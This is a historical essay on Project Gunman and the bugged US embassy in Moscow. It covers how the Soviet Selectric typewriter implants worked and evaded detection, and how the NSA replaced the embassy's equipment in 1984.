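# Project Gunman and the bugged Moscow embassy as precedents for distrusting all equipment

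## The Moscow embassy, its two buildings and the idea of distrusting all equipment

Project Gunman was a secret 1984 operation in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) replaced the electronic equipment in the American embassy in Moscow and searched the old machines for Soviet bugs. The NSA found bugs in the embassy's IBM Selectric typewriters. Nearby, Soviet workers were putting up a new American embassy office building with listening devices built into its structure. Work on that building stopped in 1985, and it opened only in 2000, after contractors had torn down the upper floors and built new ones. In both cases, American officials had to decide how to keep working when any machine, or the building itself, might contain an implant, which is a hidden device or alteration that makes equipment or a building serve an adversary.

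### What an embassy has to keep secret

Diplomats report home on their talks with the host government, and their own government sends back instructions, arguments to use and plans in case the talks fail. Anyone who reads these messages knows the other side's position before the meeting starts.

In October 1964, after security engineers had found Soviet microphones in the embassy's walls, officials tried to estimate how much the leak had harmed U.S. foreign policy. Their memorandum, the State Department's *Estimate of Damage to U.S. Foreign Policy Interests* (2001), records a judgment by NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that for some years the Soviets could read most, if not all, of the telegrams between Washington and Moscow, and between Washington and its posts in Eastern Europe. Reviewers therefore assumed that everything had leaked and searched twelve years of crises and negotiations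 for signs of harm. They found very little. The cable that stood out, from May 1953, set out plans to resume fighting in Korea if Moscow's side refused the coming armistice proposal. Reading it may have persuaded Moscow to accept a settlement, which would not have harmed the United States.

The reviewers suspected that Moscow valued the source more than anything it could do with a single message, chiefly because the source might one day warn of an American attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, risked exposing the source at least once, when he told Ambassador Foy Kohler that he had read Kohler's message opposing the sale of large-diameter pipe to the Soviet Union. A few months before the October memorandum, Bannerman had left more possibilities open in *Preliminary Damage Assessment of the Technical Surveillance Penetration of the U.S. Embassy*, where he wrote that the Soviets might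 never have obtained the material, that it might not have reached decision-makers, or that they might not have acted on it in ways Americans could observe. He was surer about the rest of the embassy's work, concluding that the Soviets must have learned what the military attachés were trying to find out, how they went about it, and a good deal about the staff's habits and opinions.

On any of these readings, a lack of visible harm is poor evidence that a building is free of bugs, because a government may use bugged equipment for years before it notices any damage.

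### Dependence on the host, and the sites that matter

An embassy has legal protection from its host country but still depends on it for basic services. *Learning from the Enemy*, NSA's published history of Gunman (Maneki, 2012), reports that the Moscow embassy got its water, electricity and heat from the Soviet state, which sometimes shut them off. Goods that did not travel as protected diplomatic cargo passed through Soviet customs, where, in Maneki's account, Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the typewriter implants.

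In 1985 a counterintelligence expert from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told senators that the embassy employed more than 200 Soviet citizens in support jobs, while the Soviet embassy in Washington gave comparable jobs only to its own nationals (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow*, 1987). The State Department had a reason beyond convenience for hiring them. Hyde (1990), in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, recounts with some scorn that its officials thought American support staff were easy for the Soviets to recruit, and preferred workers whom everyone knew to be reporting to the KGB, the Soviet security service.

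Most of the story takes place in two Moscow office buildings. The Americans moved into the old chancery (embassy office building) in 1953. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes it as a former apartment house, cramped and unsafe. Moscow's bugged typewriters were there. A new office building was to replace it on a ten-acre site nearby. The American consulate in Leningrad had three of the sixteen bugged typewriters, and Hyde mentions microphones there that had worked for many years before anyone found them. The ambassador lived in a separate residence, Spaso House.

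### Chronology, 1952 to 2000

The typewriter and Gunman dates below come from Maneki, the two construction agreements from Hyde, and most of the building's other dates from Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1952 | American security staff find a microphone inside a carved Great Seal of the United States at Spaso House |
| 1953 | The embassy moves into the old chancery |
| 1964 | Engineers find a network of microphones in the old chancery's walls |
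| 1969 | The two governments agree to exchange sites for new embassies |
| 1972 | They agree on construction terms, including Soviet labor and materials in Moscow |
| October 1976 | The first of the known bugged typewriters ships to Moscow |
| September 1979 | Builders lay the cornerstone of the new office building |
| August 1983 | NSA learns that a friendly government has found a Soviet bug in its own embassy |
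| February 1984 | President Ronald Reagan approves Project Gunman |
| July 1984 | An NSA technician finds the first typewriter implant |
| August 1985 | The American project director orders work on the new building to stop |
| May 2000 | The new office building opens |

Soviet schoolchildren gave the Great Seal carving to Ambassador Averell Harriman in August 1945, and it hung in Spaso House until 1952. The Soviets could switch the microphone inside it on and off from outside the building, and a search was almost certain to miss it while it was off. George Kennan, who was ambassador when the device was found, wrote in memoirs quoted by Hyde that the usual detection equipment had revealed nothing. Technicians found the device only because they decided to look again, in case their methods were out of date.

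The 1964 discovery began when Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector who had worked against Americans in the Soviet Union, told US officials which embassy offices the Soviets were listening to. *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats*, a chapter in the State Department's history of its security bureau, describes how two engineers confirmed the tip. They spent ten days demolishing the military attaché's office on the tenth floor. They pulled out the wiring, tore up the parquet and removed the plaster with jackhammers, but found nothing. Then they cut the radiator from its pipe and saw a hole about three-sixteenths of an inch across in the wall behind it. A microphone was a foot inside the wall. There were more microphones behind other radiators, and cables led up to a 4-by-16-foot metal grill that served as an antenna under the concrete of the attic floor.

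Nobody seems to have settled how many bugs there were. The department's history gives 52 in its text and 64 in a caption, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug* gives 40. Bannerman said they got there because the Soviets had complete control of the building during construction. The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *Bugged Brick from U.S. Embassy Moscow* is a bug from the same embassy and decade. A hollow tube in a narrow hole through the brick carries sound to the electronics, so almost nothing shows from the room.

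One of the engineers then went to the new American embassy in Warsaw and found 37 microphones behind its radiators. The deputy chief of mission's office had none behind its radiators, but it had one behind the baseboard, which led the engineer to a second network of 17. He later guessed that the Soviets had meant the baseboard microphones as a decoy, so that a searcher would find them and stop looking. Whether or not he was right, finding one network had given little indication of what else was in the building.

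### Total equipment distrust

Total equipment distrust is the policy of treating every device at a site as compromised until someone has replaced or cleared it, even without evidence against that device. The phrase is a working name, not an NSA term, but it describes the plan NSA made after the 1983 warning. That warning did not point to any particular machine in the American embassy, and the foreign government's bug was not even in a typewriter. According to Maneki, NSA's analysts reasoned that making such a device took a large modern industry, so the Soviets had probably made more of them, and that if the Soviets would go to this trouble against an American ally, they would surely do so against the United States. NSA therefore set out to replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall, but it could not get enough typewriters to replace them all.

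Suspicion of one device, by contrast, starts from a clue, such as Nosenko's list of offices, and does not extend to equipment the clue doesn't implicate.

A routine bug sweep is easier to confuse with total equipment distrust because it also covers a whole site. But in a sweep, whatever the searchers fail to flag stays in service, so the result can be no better than their instruments. In 1959 the Moscow embassy's security officer admitted that the State Department had no equipment able to detect the newest kinds of bug. Most bugs found up to then had been found by hand. Under total equipment distrust, a machine that passes a weak search is still suspect. Machines are still cleared by searching them, but the search must meet a higher standard before a machine goes back into use.

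The embassy's diplomats assumed that the Soviets overheard them. Veterans told reporters in 1964 that nobody had ever thought the embassy secure, and from 1960 diplomats could hold sensitive talks in a "bubble", a clear plastic room set up inside an ordinary one. The bubble protected conversations but not documents being typed. Before 1984, American officials trusted the office machines and, according to Maneki, believed that the Soviets were using only devices that picked up sound in rooms.

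*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines "zero trust", a term from computer network security, as giving no user or device implicit trust because of where it is or who owns it. The system must check both user and device before it opens a session with any protected resource, and its designers should assume that an attacker is already inside. That assumption is close to the one NSA made in 1984, but the remedy is very different. Rose and colleagues write that an organization cannot reach zero trust simply by replacing its technology wholesale, and they advise moving step by step. Zero trust also still relies on some hardware that its users take to be sound, because a machine has to carry out the checks, and they are worth little if an adversary has altered it. The guidance lists subversion of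 the decision process among the threats to such a system. A bugged electric typewriter would never face a check, because it does not request access to anything on a network.

### Who tells the story

Nearly everyone who has written about these events had a stake in them. Maneki was a historian at NSA, which publishes the history with a note that it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position. The history draws on interviews with NSA staff and on internal reports, some written within months of the find, so its dates and technical details are probably as good as any the public will get. But it is an agency's account of its own success. It praises the leadership, the planning and the technicians, and it records that Gunman raised NSA's standing in embassy security, a field in which the agency had been at odds with the State Department for years. Claims that only NSA could check, such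 as the claim that nobody tampered with the replacement equipment on its way to Moscow, deserve more caution than the dates.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent its report to other senators in April 1987, during a scandal over Marine guards at the embassy and within days of closed hearings with State Department and intelligence agency officials. The committee had better access than any outside writer, but it had also been fighting the department over money for embassy security and wanted the new building demolished. Because details of the bugging stayed secret, readers had to trust its description of the most massive bugging operation in history.

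Henry Hyde was the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee. His 1990 statement condemns the State Department, though he also blames the intelligence agencies for thinking they could find and disarm any bug. He is useful on the negotiations but less careful elsewhere. He says the Soviets handed over the Great Seal in 1952, but that is the year the Americans found the microphone in it. GAO, which audits for Congress, was not a party to these quarrels, but its *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) is about why the construction ran late and over budget.

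The diplomats' account survives mostly in oral histories. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) interviewed Arthur Hartman, ambassador in Moscow from 1981 to 1987, twelve years after he left the post. He blamed Henry Kissinger for forcing through the 1972 agreement and the State Department's builders for not caring what the Soviets put into the walls. Hartman had a reputation to defend, because Hyde had accused him by name of resisting security improvements and playing down the typewriter bugs.

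The Foreign Service Journal (2024) prints the recollections of John Bainbridge, a State Department security engineer who inspected the embassy in 1978 and admits that for six years nobody understood the attack on the typewriters. He gives the same count as NSA, thirteen bugged machines in Moscow and three in Leningrad. His agreement lends the count some support, since he worked for the department that NSA had criticized. NSA's engineers are nearly the only witnesses to how the implants worked, because the agency took the devices apart itself instead of hiring a contractor.

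## How the typewriter implant worked and what it gave away

The implant recorded which keys a typist pressed and sent the record out of the building by radio. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, an online reconstruction of the device, describes it as one of the world's first keystroke loggers. The implant captured letters and telegrams as secretaries typed them, before encryption, so good ciphers gave the embassy no protection.

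Maneki summarizes what NSA's engineers found when they took the device apart. Crypto Museum also explains the typewriter itself and marks parts of its account of the electronics as educated guesses.

### From keystroke to radio burst

In most typewriters, each letter had its own metal arm, which swung up against an inked ribbon. IBM's Selectric had a ball instead, with all the characters embossed on its surface. When the typist pressed a key, the ball turned and tilted until the right character faced the paper, then struck the ribbon.

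The ball of the Selectric II carried 88 characters in four rows of 22. Half of the ball held the small letters and the other half held the capitals, and the shift key turned the ball halfway round to switch between them. Within either half, then, the typewriter had 44 positions to choose from, eleven in each of four rows. It chose among them with a mechanical code:

1. The typist presses a key, and the key's lever pushes down a metal strip called an interposer. Every key has its own interposer, with its own pattern of lugs (small projections) and gaps along the lower edge.
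2. The typewriter drives the interposer forward. Each lug pushes one bail, a moving metal arm, and each gap leaves its bail where it was.
3. Six bails control the ball, two for its tilt and four for its rotation. A seventh handles special keys such as shift and carriage return.
4. A linkage combines the movements of the six bails into one tilt and one rotation, and the ball prints the character.

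Maneki calls the parts that the Soviets replaced "bails", but Crypto Museum identifies them as latch interposers, which are separate parts that the bails push. Each bail moves together with its interposer, so the difference in names does not change what the implant could read.

An ordinary Selectric therefore turned every character into six yes-or-no movements before printing it. Soviet engineers only had to sense six small pieces of metal, rather than track the spinning ball, and they used magnets to do this without touching the metal.

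IBM made the bails from magnetic metal. The Soviets replaced the six relevant ones with copies made of non-magnetic metal, each with a very strong magnet in its tip. An ordinary aluminum bar near the tips supported the keyboard's guide combs. The Soviets replaced it with a hollow bar that held the electronics, including six magnetometers (sensors that measure magnetic fields), one opposite each magnet. Magnetic fields pass through aluminum, so the sensors could work inside the closed bar. When a bail moved, the sensor opposite its magnet registered the change in the magnetic field. Crypto Museum thinks the sensors were probably small coils, although nobody has published their exact type.

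The electronics digitized the six signals, compressed them into a four-bit word, and stored it. The memory held eight words. When it was full, a transmitter in the bar sent the contents to Soviet receivers as a burst transmission, a very short radio pulse, in the 30, 60 or 90 megahertz range. In some versions a special screw connected the transmitter to the typewriter's metal linkage, which served as the antenna.

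A typist working at five keystrokes a second, or about 60 words a minute, would fill the implant's eight-character memory in 1.6 seconds. A page of 2,000 characters would set off 250 bursts, each carrying only 32 bits of text. If the typist stopped before the memory was full, the last few characters would stay there until more typing filled it.

Johnson (1999), in the NSA history *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, instead describes sensors that picked up tiny fluctuations in current as the ball turned. Maneki's version is probably the right one, because it draws on the engineers' own reports and explains why the Soviets put magnets on six mechanical parts. Johnson covers the device in a single paragraph.

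### A word in the typewriter's code

Crypto Museum labels the two tilt lugs T1 and T2, and the four rotation lugs R1, R2, R2A and R5. Its tables of codes come down to two sums. Count a lug as 1 if the interposer has it and as 0 if there is a gap:

- tilt = 3 − T1 − (2 × T2)
- rotation = 5 − R1 − (2 × R2) − (2 × R2A) − (5 × R5)

Tilt runs from 0 to 3 and picks the row. Rotation runs from +5 to −5 and picks the place in the row.

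The example below uses the word "pact". The letters' positions on the ball are assumed, but the codes follow from the sums.

| Letter | Tilt | Rotation | Lugs on the interposer | T1 T2 R1 R2 R2A R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | +2 | R1, R2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| a | 2 | −2 | T1, R2, R5 | 1 0 0 1 0 1 |
| c | 1 | −2 | T2, R2, R5 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| t | 1 | 0 | T2, R1, R2, R2A | 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

For the letter "a", the T1 lug reduces the tilt from 3 to 2. The rotation starts at 5, and the R2 and R5 lugs subtract two and five steps, leaving −2. The letter "c" has the same rotation but is in a different row, so its code differs only in the two tilt bits. Each 1 in the last column represents a magnet that moves in the altered typewriter.

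Six bits allow 64 patterns, and the typewriter used 44 of them. The hyphen's pattern was six zeros, which moved no bail, so the sensors registered nothing and the Soviets got no hyphens. Maneki says the implant missed the hyphen because the ball did not have to move to print it, but Crypto Museum's tables indicate that the bails, not the ball, stayed still.

### Forty-four positions in sixteen codes

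The implant did not monitor the seventh bail, so it missed shift, space, backspace, tab and carriage return. Capitals came out as small letters, words ran together, and a typist's corrections looked like extra letters. Shifted punctuation came out as the unshifted character on the same key. In Crypto Museum's example, a note about a meeting in "(room A-23)" becomes "8rooma239", which a reader could easily take to mean room 239.

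That text has all six bits intact, but the implant kept only four. Four bits allow 16 codes, so each code stood for an average of 2.75 of the 44 positions. The later Selectric III had 96 characters on its ball, with 48 positions in each half, or three per code.

The Soviets' method of assigning the codes is not public. Maneki says only that the implant compressed the signals into a "four-bit frequency select word", without explaining the phrase. Crypto Museum considers it possible that the Soviets had only four-bit circuits and spread each character over more than one word, but thinks it more likely that they sorted the letters by how often they occur in English.

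The second explanation better fits Maneki's account, in which the memory held eight characters of four bits each and some ambiguity remained about what the typist had typed. If every character had taken two four-bit words, the memory would have filled after four keystrokes, in 0.8 seconds, and the compression would have lost no information.

In Crypto Museum's example, each of the nine most common letters gets its own code. The other seventeen letters share six codes, and the last code covers punctuation. The nine common letters make up about 70 percent of ordinary English, so about seven in ten letters would have an unambiguous code.

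Context would settle most of the rest. In "pact", the "a" and the "t" are among the nine. Suppose "p" shares a code with "b" and "v", and "c" shares one with "u" and "w". The Soviet analyst then has nine possible readings, from "pact" to "vawt", and only "pact" is an English word. Longer words are easier, because each extra letter rules out more of the wrong readings.

Context helps much less with an unfamiliar surname, and hardly at all with a number. Crypto Museum leaves digits out of its illustration, but suggests that the Soviets could have made room for them by grouping more characters together or by giving digits the same codes as letters. Either way, a reader could tell that a telegram proposed a date or a quantity and still be unsure which date or quantity it was. A clerk who knew the subject might fill in some of these gaps from other sources.

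NSA's analysts could work out only how the Soviets probably recovered the text, using the same kind of reasoning from probability. The agency's technical report on recovering text from the Selectric III, which Maneki cites, is dated July 1991, seven years after the discovery.

### How the implant escaped detection

The Soviets had prepared for searchers to look at the typewriter, scan it for hidden electronics and listen for its radio signal.

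The hollow bar was hard to open and looked like a single piece of metal. An NSA engineer told Maneki's interviewers that he could not see that it opened at all. According to Crypto Museum, even a trained IBM service engineer could not have told it from the original bar. Taking the typewriter apart was therefore not enough to find the implant, and searchers needed an X-ray.

American teams also used nonlinear junction detectors, which can find even electronics that are switched off. The detector sends a radio signal at one frequency. Semiconductor parts distort the signal and send some of it back at multiples of that frequency, called harmonics, which the detector picks up. The implant's designers built it to filter out harmonics. Maneki takes this as a sign that the Soviets knew which tools the American inspectors carried.

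The implants' radio signals were hard to detect. Much of the American teams' equipment dated from the 1950s. Spectrum analyzers, which show how much radio energy is present at each frequency, needed time to display a signal, and the older models lost the burst before anyone could recognize it. The Soviets also set the implants to transmit in the same bands as their television stations, a technique called snuggling. Anyone scanning those bands expected a strong signal, so a brief, weak one beside it was easy to miss.

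Newer analyzers had memory and could add up the energy received over a period, so they might have caught the bursts. Maneki says this would still have taken luck. The typewriter and the implant both had to be on, and the analyzer had to be tuned to the right range. Somebody also had to be typing during the sweep, because the implant transmitted only when its memory filled.

The Soviets could switch the implants off from outside the building whenever inspectors were at work. Bainbridge, who inspected the embassy in 1978, suspected they had done this. In The Foreign Service Journal, he says he fears the Soviets realized some time after his visit that they could turn the devices back on.

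Low power made the signal harder to detect but also limited its range. A radio wave at 60 megahertz is five meters long, so a typewriter's metal linkage makes a poor antenna for it, and the Selectric's heavy aluminum frame blocked some of the signal. Crypto Museum concludes that the Soviets must have been listening from very near the embassy, perhaps even near the typewriter's room. In 1978 American inspectors found an antenna in one of the embassy's chimneys. Johnson reports that it was the right size for 60 and 90 megahertz but had no known purpose. Crypto Museum suggests that it relayed signals from the first bugged typewriters to the listening post.

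### The sixteen typewriters

The table below lists the sixteen bugged typewriters. Maneki gives the dates and power sources, and Crypto Museum gives the typewriter models, the version numbers, and the split of the Leningrad machines between two dates.

| Site | Delivered | Typewriters | Model | Power | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | October 1976 | 1 | Selectric II | Battery | 1 |
| Moscow | April 1977 | 2 | Selectric II | Battery | 1 |
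| Moscow | November 1977 | 1 | Selectric II | Mains | 2 |
| Moscow | February 1982 | 5 | Selectric II | Mains | 3 |
| Moscow | January 1984 | 4 | Selectric III | Mains | 5 |
| Leningrad | April 1977 | 2 | Selectric II | Battery | 1 |
| Leningrad | March 1982 | 1 | Selectric II | Battery | 4 |

Maneki's figures imply that four typewriters with the more advanced mains-powered implant arrived in January 1984. She says that nine of the Moscow typewriters had this implant and that five of these arrived in February 1982. Crypto Museum also lists four, all Selectric IIIs, which matches NSA's total of four Selectric IIIs among the sixteen.

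Maneki and Crypto Museum both count five generations of implant but divide them differently. Maneki lists three battery-powered types, with eight, nine or ten cells, and two mains-powered types. Crypto Museum's text gives the same split, but its table of deliveries lists two battery versions and three mains versions. Maneki's split fits her account of the deliveries, which groups the nine advanced mains implants together and treats the first mains implant separately. Crypto Museum may have counted the advanced type twice because the Soviets fitted it to two models of typewriter.

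Johnson and Maneki also disagree about how many bugged typewriters were in the first shipment back to NSA. Johnson says there were ten. Maneki says six of the forty-four typewriters in that shipment were bugged, and that later searches found seven more in Moscow and three in Leningrad. Her figures are more detailed and add up to sixteen, the total in both histories.

Batteries and mains power each had a drawback. Batteries run down, so the Soviets included a way to check the voltage in the later battery versions, by removing a screw at the end of the bar and inserting a probe. Johnson reports that batteries in the typewriters were dated 1976 and 1979. The 1979 batteries could have arrived with the Leningrad typewriter in 1982. But if they came from a Moscow machine, someone must have opened it after delivery to change them, because all the Moscow machines had arrived by April 1977.

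Versions that ran on mains power didn't depend on batteries, and they also gave off a signal that showed whether the typewriter was on. But they needed a modified power switch, and in 1984 an odd-looking switch led an NSA technician to the first implant discovered. The battery versions didn't alter the power components, so an inspector who X-rayed only those components in 1978 found nothing.

Searchers found sixteen implants, but the Soviets may have installed more. Crypto Museum thinks other countries' embassies very likely had the same implant, given the work that went into it, but has seen no evidence of this. NSA looked into American embassies around the world, and Maneki reports no further cases.

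### What the press reported in 1985

The story became public on March 25, 1985, when CBS reported that Soviet agents had put tiny sensing devices in about a dozen embassy typewriters, which was close to the actual number. According to CBS, antennas hidden in the embassy's walls picked up the text and relayed it to a listening post outside. Crypto Museum calls the hidden antennas highly unlikely because inspectors had searched the building thoroughly, but its own suggestion about the chimney antenna is similar. CBS may have been partly right about the first few typewriters.

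Reporters were less accurate about how the device read the keys. In June 1985 *Discover* magazine printed a bugging expert's theory that a simple microphone picked up the sound of the typewriter. The expert said the ball took a different time to reach each letter, so a computer could identify the letters by measuring the intervals. An NSA engineer told Maneki's interviewers that this was a good idea but wrong, because the implant used neither sound nor timing. The method would also have worked badly, because each of the eleven rotations has four characters, one in each row, and they could not have been distinguished by rotation time.

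*Time* had guessed in April that the Soviets somehow gave each character its own electronic or magnetic signature. Maneki cites this as an example of the press underestimating the device, but it is fairly accurate as a one-line description, since each character did produce its own pattern of moving magnets. According to another story from that time, the implant sent its data out through the typewriter's power cord. Crypto Museum doubts this because the embassy filtered its power lines.

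### How much the Soviets learned

Maneki calls the typewriters a lucrative source for the Soviets and says the damage is hard to quantify because the operation lasted about eight years. She gives no example of a secret the Soviets learned this way or of a decision it affected.

The FBI tried but failed to find out when each of the sixteen typewriters had arrived, which office it had been in and who had used it. The embassy and the consulate destroyed their records every two years, and staff changed posts about as often, so nobody had kept a continuous inventory. NSA's engineering reports give delivery dates, but these do not show what anyone typed on the machines over the next several years.

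Johnson nonetheless places bugged typewriters with the deputy chief of mission in Moscow, the human rights officer, and the consul general in Leningrad. Others were in less sensitive places, and he says that one in the agricultural attaché's office yielded some of the best information. He may be describing where the typewriters were when searchers collected them in 1984, in which case the FBI could still have been unable to trace their earlier history. He doesn't explain how anyone knew which machines had been most useful to the Soviets.

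The figure of eight years applies only to the first typewriter, so it makes the operation sound larger than it was. The Moscow embassy had four of the known machines from November 1977 to February 1982, nine for the next two years, and all thirteen only from January 1984. If each one transmitted from the month of its delivery until the discovery in July 1984, they add up to about 43 years of use, compared with 104 if all thirteen had worked for eight years. The true figure is probably below 43, because batteries ran down and the Soviets sometimes switched the implants off.

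The embassy used about 250 Selectrics, so the thirteen bugged ones were roughly one in twenty. Bainbridge says the Soviets could not control where in the building a typewriter would end up, so they bugged as many as they could. Johnson thinks they could pick out typewriters intended for sensitive work. Some of these had Tempest modifications, which reduce the stray signals that equipment gives off, and the KGB could look for the modifications while the typewriters were in transit.

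Maneki's figures give Johnson's view some support. The forty-four typewriters in the first shipment came from the most sensitive parts of the embassy, and six of them, about one in seven, had implants. Among the roughly 200 others, the rate was about one in thirty. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the bugged machines tended to end up in the more sensitive areas.

The Soviets' handling of their own typewriters is also evidence of how much they thought such an attack could yield. They barred their staff from using electric typewriters for classified work. They shipped manual typewriters for that work to their embassies only as diplomatic cargo, and staff kept the machines in sealed containers when not in use.

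The State Department's own damage assessment team produced a report dated July 11, 1985. The declassified original of Maneki's history cites the report, but the government has withheld the passage that draws on it.

Hyde reports that Ambassador Hartman told members of Congress in 1985 that the typewriter bugging was less serious than people believed. According to Hyde, Hartman also said that the embassy could work securely despite any electronic bugging, and that being overheard even helped him because it gave him another channel to the Soviet leadership. Hyde relied on newspaper reports for this, but Johnson also says the ambassador was reluctant to accept the discovery.

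In April 1987, a week after he left his post, Hartman gave a telephone interview for the Los Angeles Times article *Didn’t Oppose Better Security, Ex-Envoy Says*, in which he denied the broader accusation that he had obstructed better security. Representative Jim Courter had accused him of lobbying against a proposal to keep Soviet employees out of the embassy compound. That dispute was about staff and has little bearing on what the typewriters revealed.

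Hartman and NSA may both have been right about the harm, because NSA judged how much the Soviets gained and Hartman judged how much the United States lost. The review of the 1964 microphones had shown that the two can be very different. Nobody could do even that kind of review for the typewriters, because there were no records of who typed what.

Hartman's claim that the embassy could work securely is weaker. Diplomats had the bubble for sensitive talks, but before July 1984 they had no reason to keep sensitive documents away from the typewriters. The same objection applies to his point about an extra channel to the Soviet leadership. An ambassador who assumes there is a hidden microphone can use it to send the other side a message, but he cannot do that with a typewriter he trusts. The Soviets would have been reading drafts he never meant them to see.

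## Replacing the equipment and guarding the replacements

The embassy's typewriters traveled to Moscow as ordinary freight, and the KGB probably bugged them in Soviet customs before delivery. NSA's engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit an implant in half an hour. Crypto Museum puts the whole job, including unpacking and repacking, at less than an hour. The boxes had no tamper-evident packaging, so embassy staff could not easily tell that someone had opened them.

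The United States already had a rule that should have kept the KGB from bugging the typewriters. According to Johnson, equipment for classified work had to travel by courier, but a small share of it "escaped" and was shipped with office furniture. He thinks the KGB may have reached the typewriters in Poland or in Moscow. Maneki, who draws on a 1985 FBI report, thinks it more likely that the KGB reached them at Soviet customs, and says there was no evidence that an American helped.

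Vince Crawley, a former writer for the State Department's security bureau, described the typewriters as locally purchased in a 2018 article in The Foreign Service Journal, but both NSA histories contradict him. If he were right, the embassy's mistake would have been buying from a bad source. According to the NSA, the typewriters were probably sound when they left the United States, and the mistake was leaving them unguarded on the way.

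A trusted source of supply is a seller or stockpile that an adversary has had no realistic chance to tamper with. A chain of custody is unbroken, recorded control of an item from its source to the place where people use it. A buyer needs both, because a chain of custody guards against tampering along the way but does not remove a bug that was already in a typewriter when couriers collected it.

### From one foreign bug to a presidential order

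NSA learned in August 1983 that a friendly government had found a Soviet bug in its embassy. Maneki does not name the government. Crypto Museum says it was France, which found the bug in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy in January 1983. But Crypto Museum's only cited source for France's role is a 2015 article by Alexander Korolkov on the website Russia Beyond the Headlines.

Lieutenant General Lincoln Faurer, NSA's director, sent analysts to examine the device. They inferred that the Soviets had made more like it and would use them against the United States. NSA also had reasons not to rely on a search inside the embassy. A person with no technical training could install the device quickly, so brief access to a machine was enough. Conventional detection equipment was likely to miss it, and all but the best-trained technicians would usually miss it even if they took the machine apart. NSA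 therefore decided to replace the embassy's equipment and bring the original machines home, where engineers could examine them more thoroughly.

Working in the United States was also safer. Maneki reports that the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs in their own embassies.

Walter Deeley, NSA's deputy director for communications security, led the planning. Faurer did not want to take the plan to the State Department, because NSA had criticized the department's security in reports for years. He also thought the CIA would mishandle the plan. NSA went to Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, who said the president should hear about the problem immediately. Admiral John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, wrote the memorandum, and President Reagan signed it in February 1984.

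NSA's liaison to the White House remembered the approval coming in record time. The administration already had reason to worry about the embassy. Johnson describes a 1982 visit in which an NSA team found cipher locks and alarms that did not work, and an FBI survey confirmed the problems.

Poindexter told the liaison to brief only Secretary of State George Shultz and William Casey, the director of central intelligence. The liaison feared he would not be able to reach Shultz when NSA needed the State Department's cooperation. After much begging, he got permission to brief one more person, Undersecretary Lawrence Eagleburger.

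Ambassador Hartman heard about the project only when NSA's representatives reached Moscow and gave him a handwritten note. Until then, the embassy had no new reason to be careful about typewriters arriving through Soviet customs. Four more bugged typewriters arrived in January 1984, five months after NSA heard about the foreign bug. They made up nearly a third of the bugged typewriters that searchers later found there. Warning the embassy earlier might have kept them out, but it might also have alerted the Soviets, and NSA did not yet know that typewriters were the target.

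### A hundred days to replace ten tons

Deeley gave his staff 100 days to replace the equipment because a slow operation was more likely to attract Soviet attention. If he counted from Reagan's signature, the deadline fell between May 11 and June 8. The shipment left in May.

The embassy had no central inventory, and NSA could not openly send people to make one. It sent telecommunications staff, who quickly gathered what they needed with help from a few trusted employees in the embassy's communications center. The diagrams and blueprints they obtained often did not match the machines that suppliers had delivered. Individual departments had also adapted their software, so NSA could not simply swap one Wang office computer for another.

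The missing records were a security problem as well as a practical one. If an inspector at the embassy found a part that was not in the drawing, it could have been an implant, or the drawing could just have been wrong.

NSA bought about 40 percent of the replacement equipment and got the rest from its own stock and other sources. Stock already in government hands was probably safer, because the Soviets would have had to reach it without knowing that it was going to Moscow. Purchases could reveal more. American offices used 110 volts and the Moscow embassy needed 220, so a seller with an order for fifty 220-volt typewriters could guess that they were going abroad. The short deadline gave some protection, since it left the Soviets little time to learn of an order and get to the goods.

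Large deliveries in spring were normal for the embassy because its outside hoist froze every winter. The Soviets were not surprised by this one, Maneki says, but after the first day they shut off the elevator for what they called preventive maintenance. The Americans had a winch on the roof, but they had to carry most of the equipment by hand. The halls were 36 inches wide, and the teletype machines barely fit through the stairways.

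The team worked from the attic, where they unpacked each new machine before carrying it down to its place. While some of them set it up, others took the old machine up to the attic and packed it in the new one's box. They started in the communications center and worked through the rest of the building. One NSA employee who took part was there for ten days.

About ten tons of equipment went in, and eleven tons came out. Maneki's sources disagree about why. Some say less equipment went in because the new models were more advanced. Others say NSA also took out bags of sensitive trash to examine.

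Hartman told the staff that the embassy's communications were being upgraded. They were happy to get new machines without paying for them out of their own budgets. Johnson gives a different cover story, that the old equipment was going home for inspection by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency. NSA may have used both, the first to explain why new equipment was arriving and the second to explain why the old equipment was leaving.

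The historian Kristie Macrakis doubts that the Soviets were fooled. In a 2019 review for The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station*, she argues that the KGB probably followed the operation because it had bugged the equipment. This is possible, but the typewriter implants could have revealed the plan only if someone had typed about it, and NSA took care to give Hartman a handwritten note. If the KGB found out, it learned too late or could not reach the machines, because six typewriters went back to the United States with their implants still inside.

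### The typewriters NSA could not replace

According to Maneki, NSA met the embassy's needs for every kind of equipment except typewriters. It could get only 50 replacements for about 250 Selectrics, because IBM's factory in Lexington, Kentucky, had used up most of its stock and European suppliers had none. NSA put the 50 new typewriters in the most sensitive parts of the embassy.

Johnson adds that typewriters were an afterthought. In their first evaluation, the planners missed that some typewriters handled classified text, and they learned how many there were only through a hurried inventory. The official in charge of the swap recalled that he "had no targeting against typewriters" and would have sent the shipment without them if they had not arrived in time. The original list included copiers and printers, which also handle text before anyone encrypts it, so the planners left out typewriters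 by oversight, not because they had decided that unencrypted text didn't matter.

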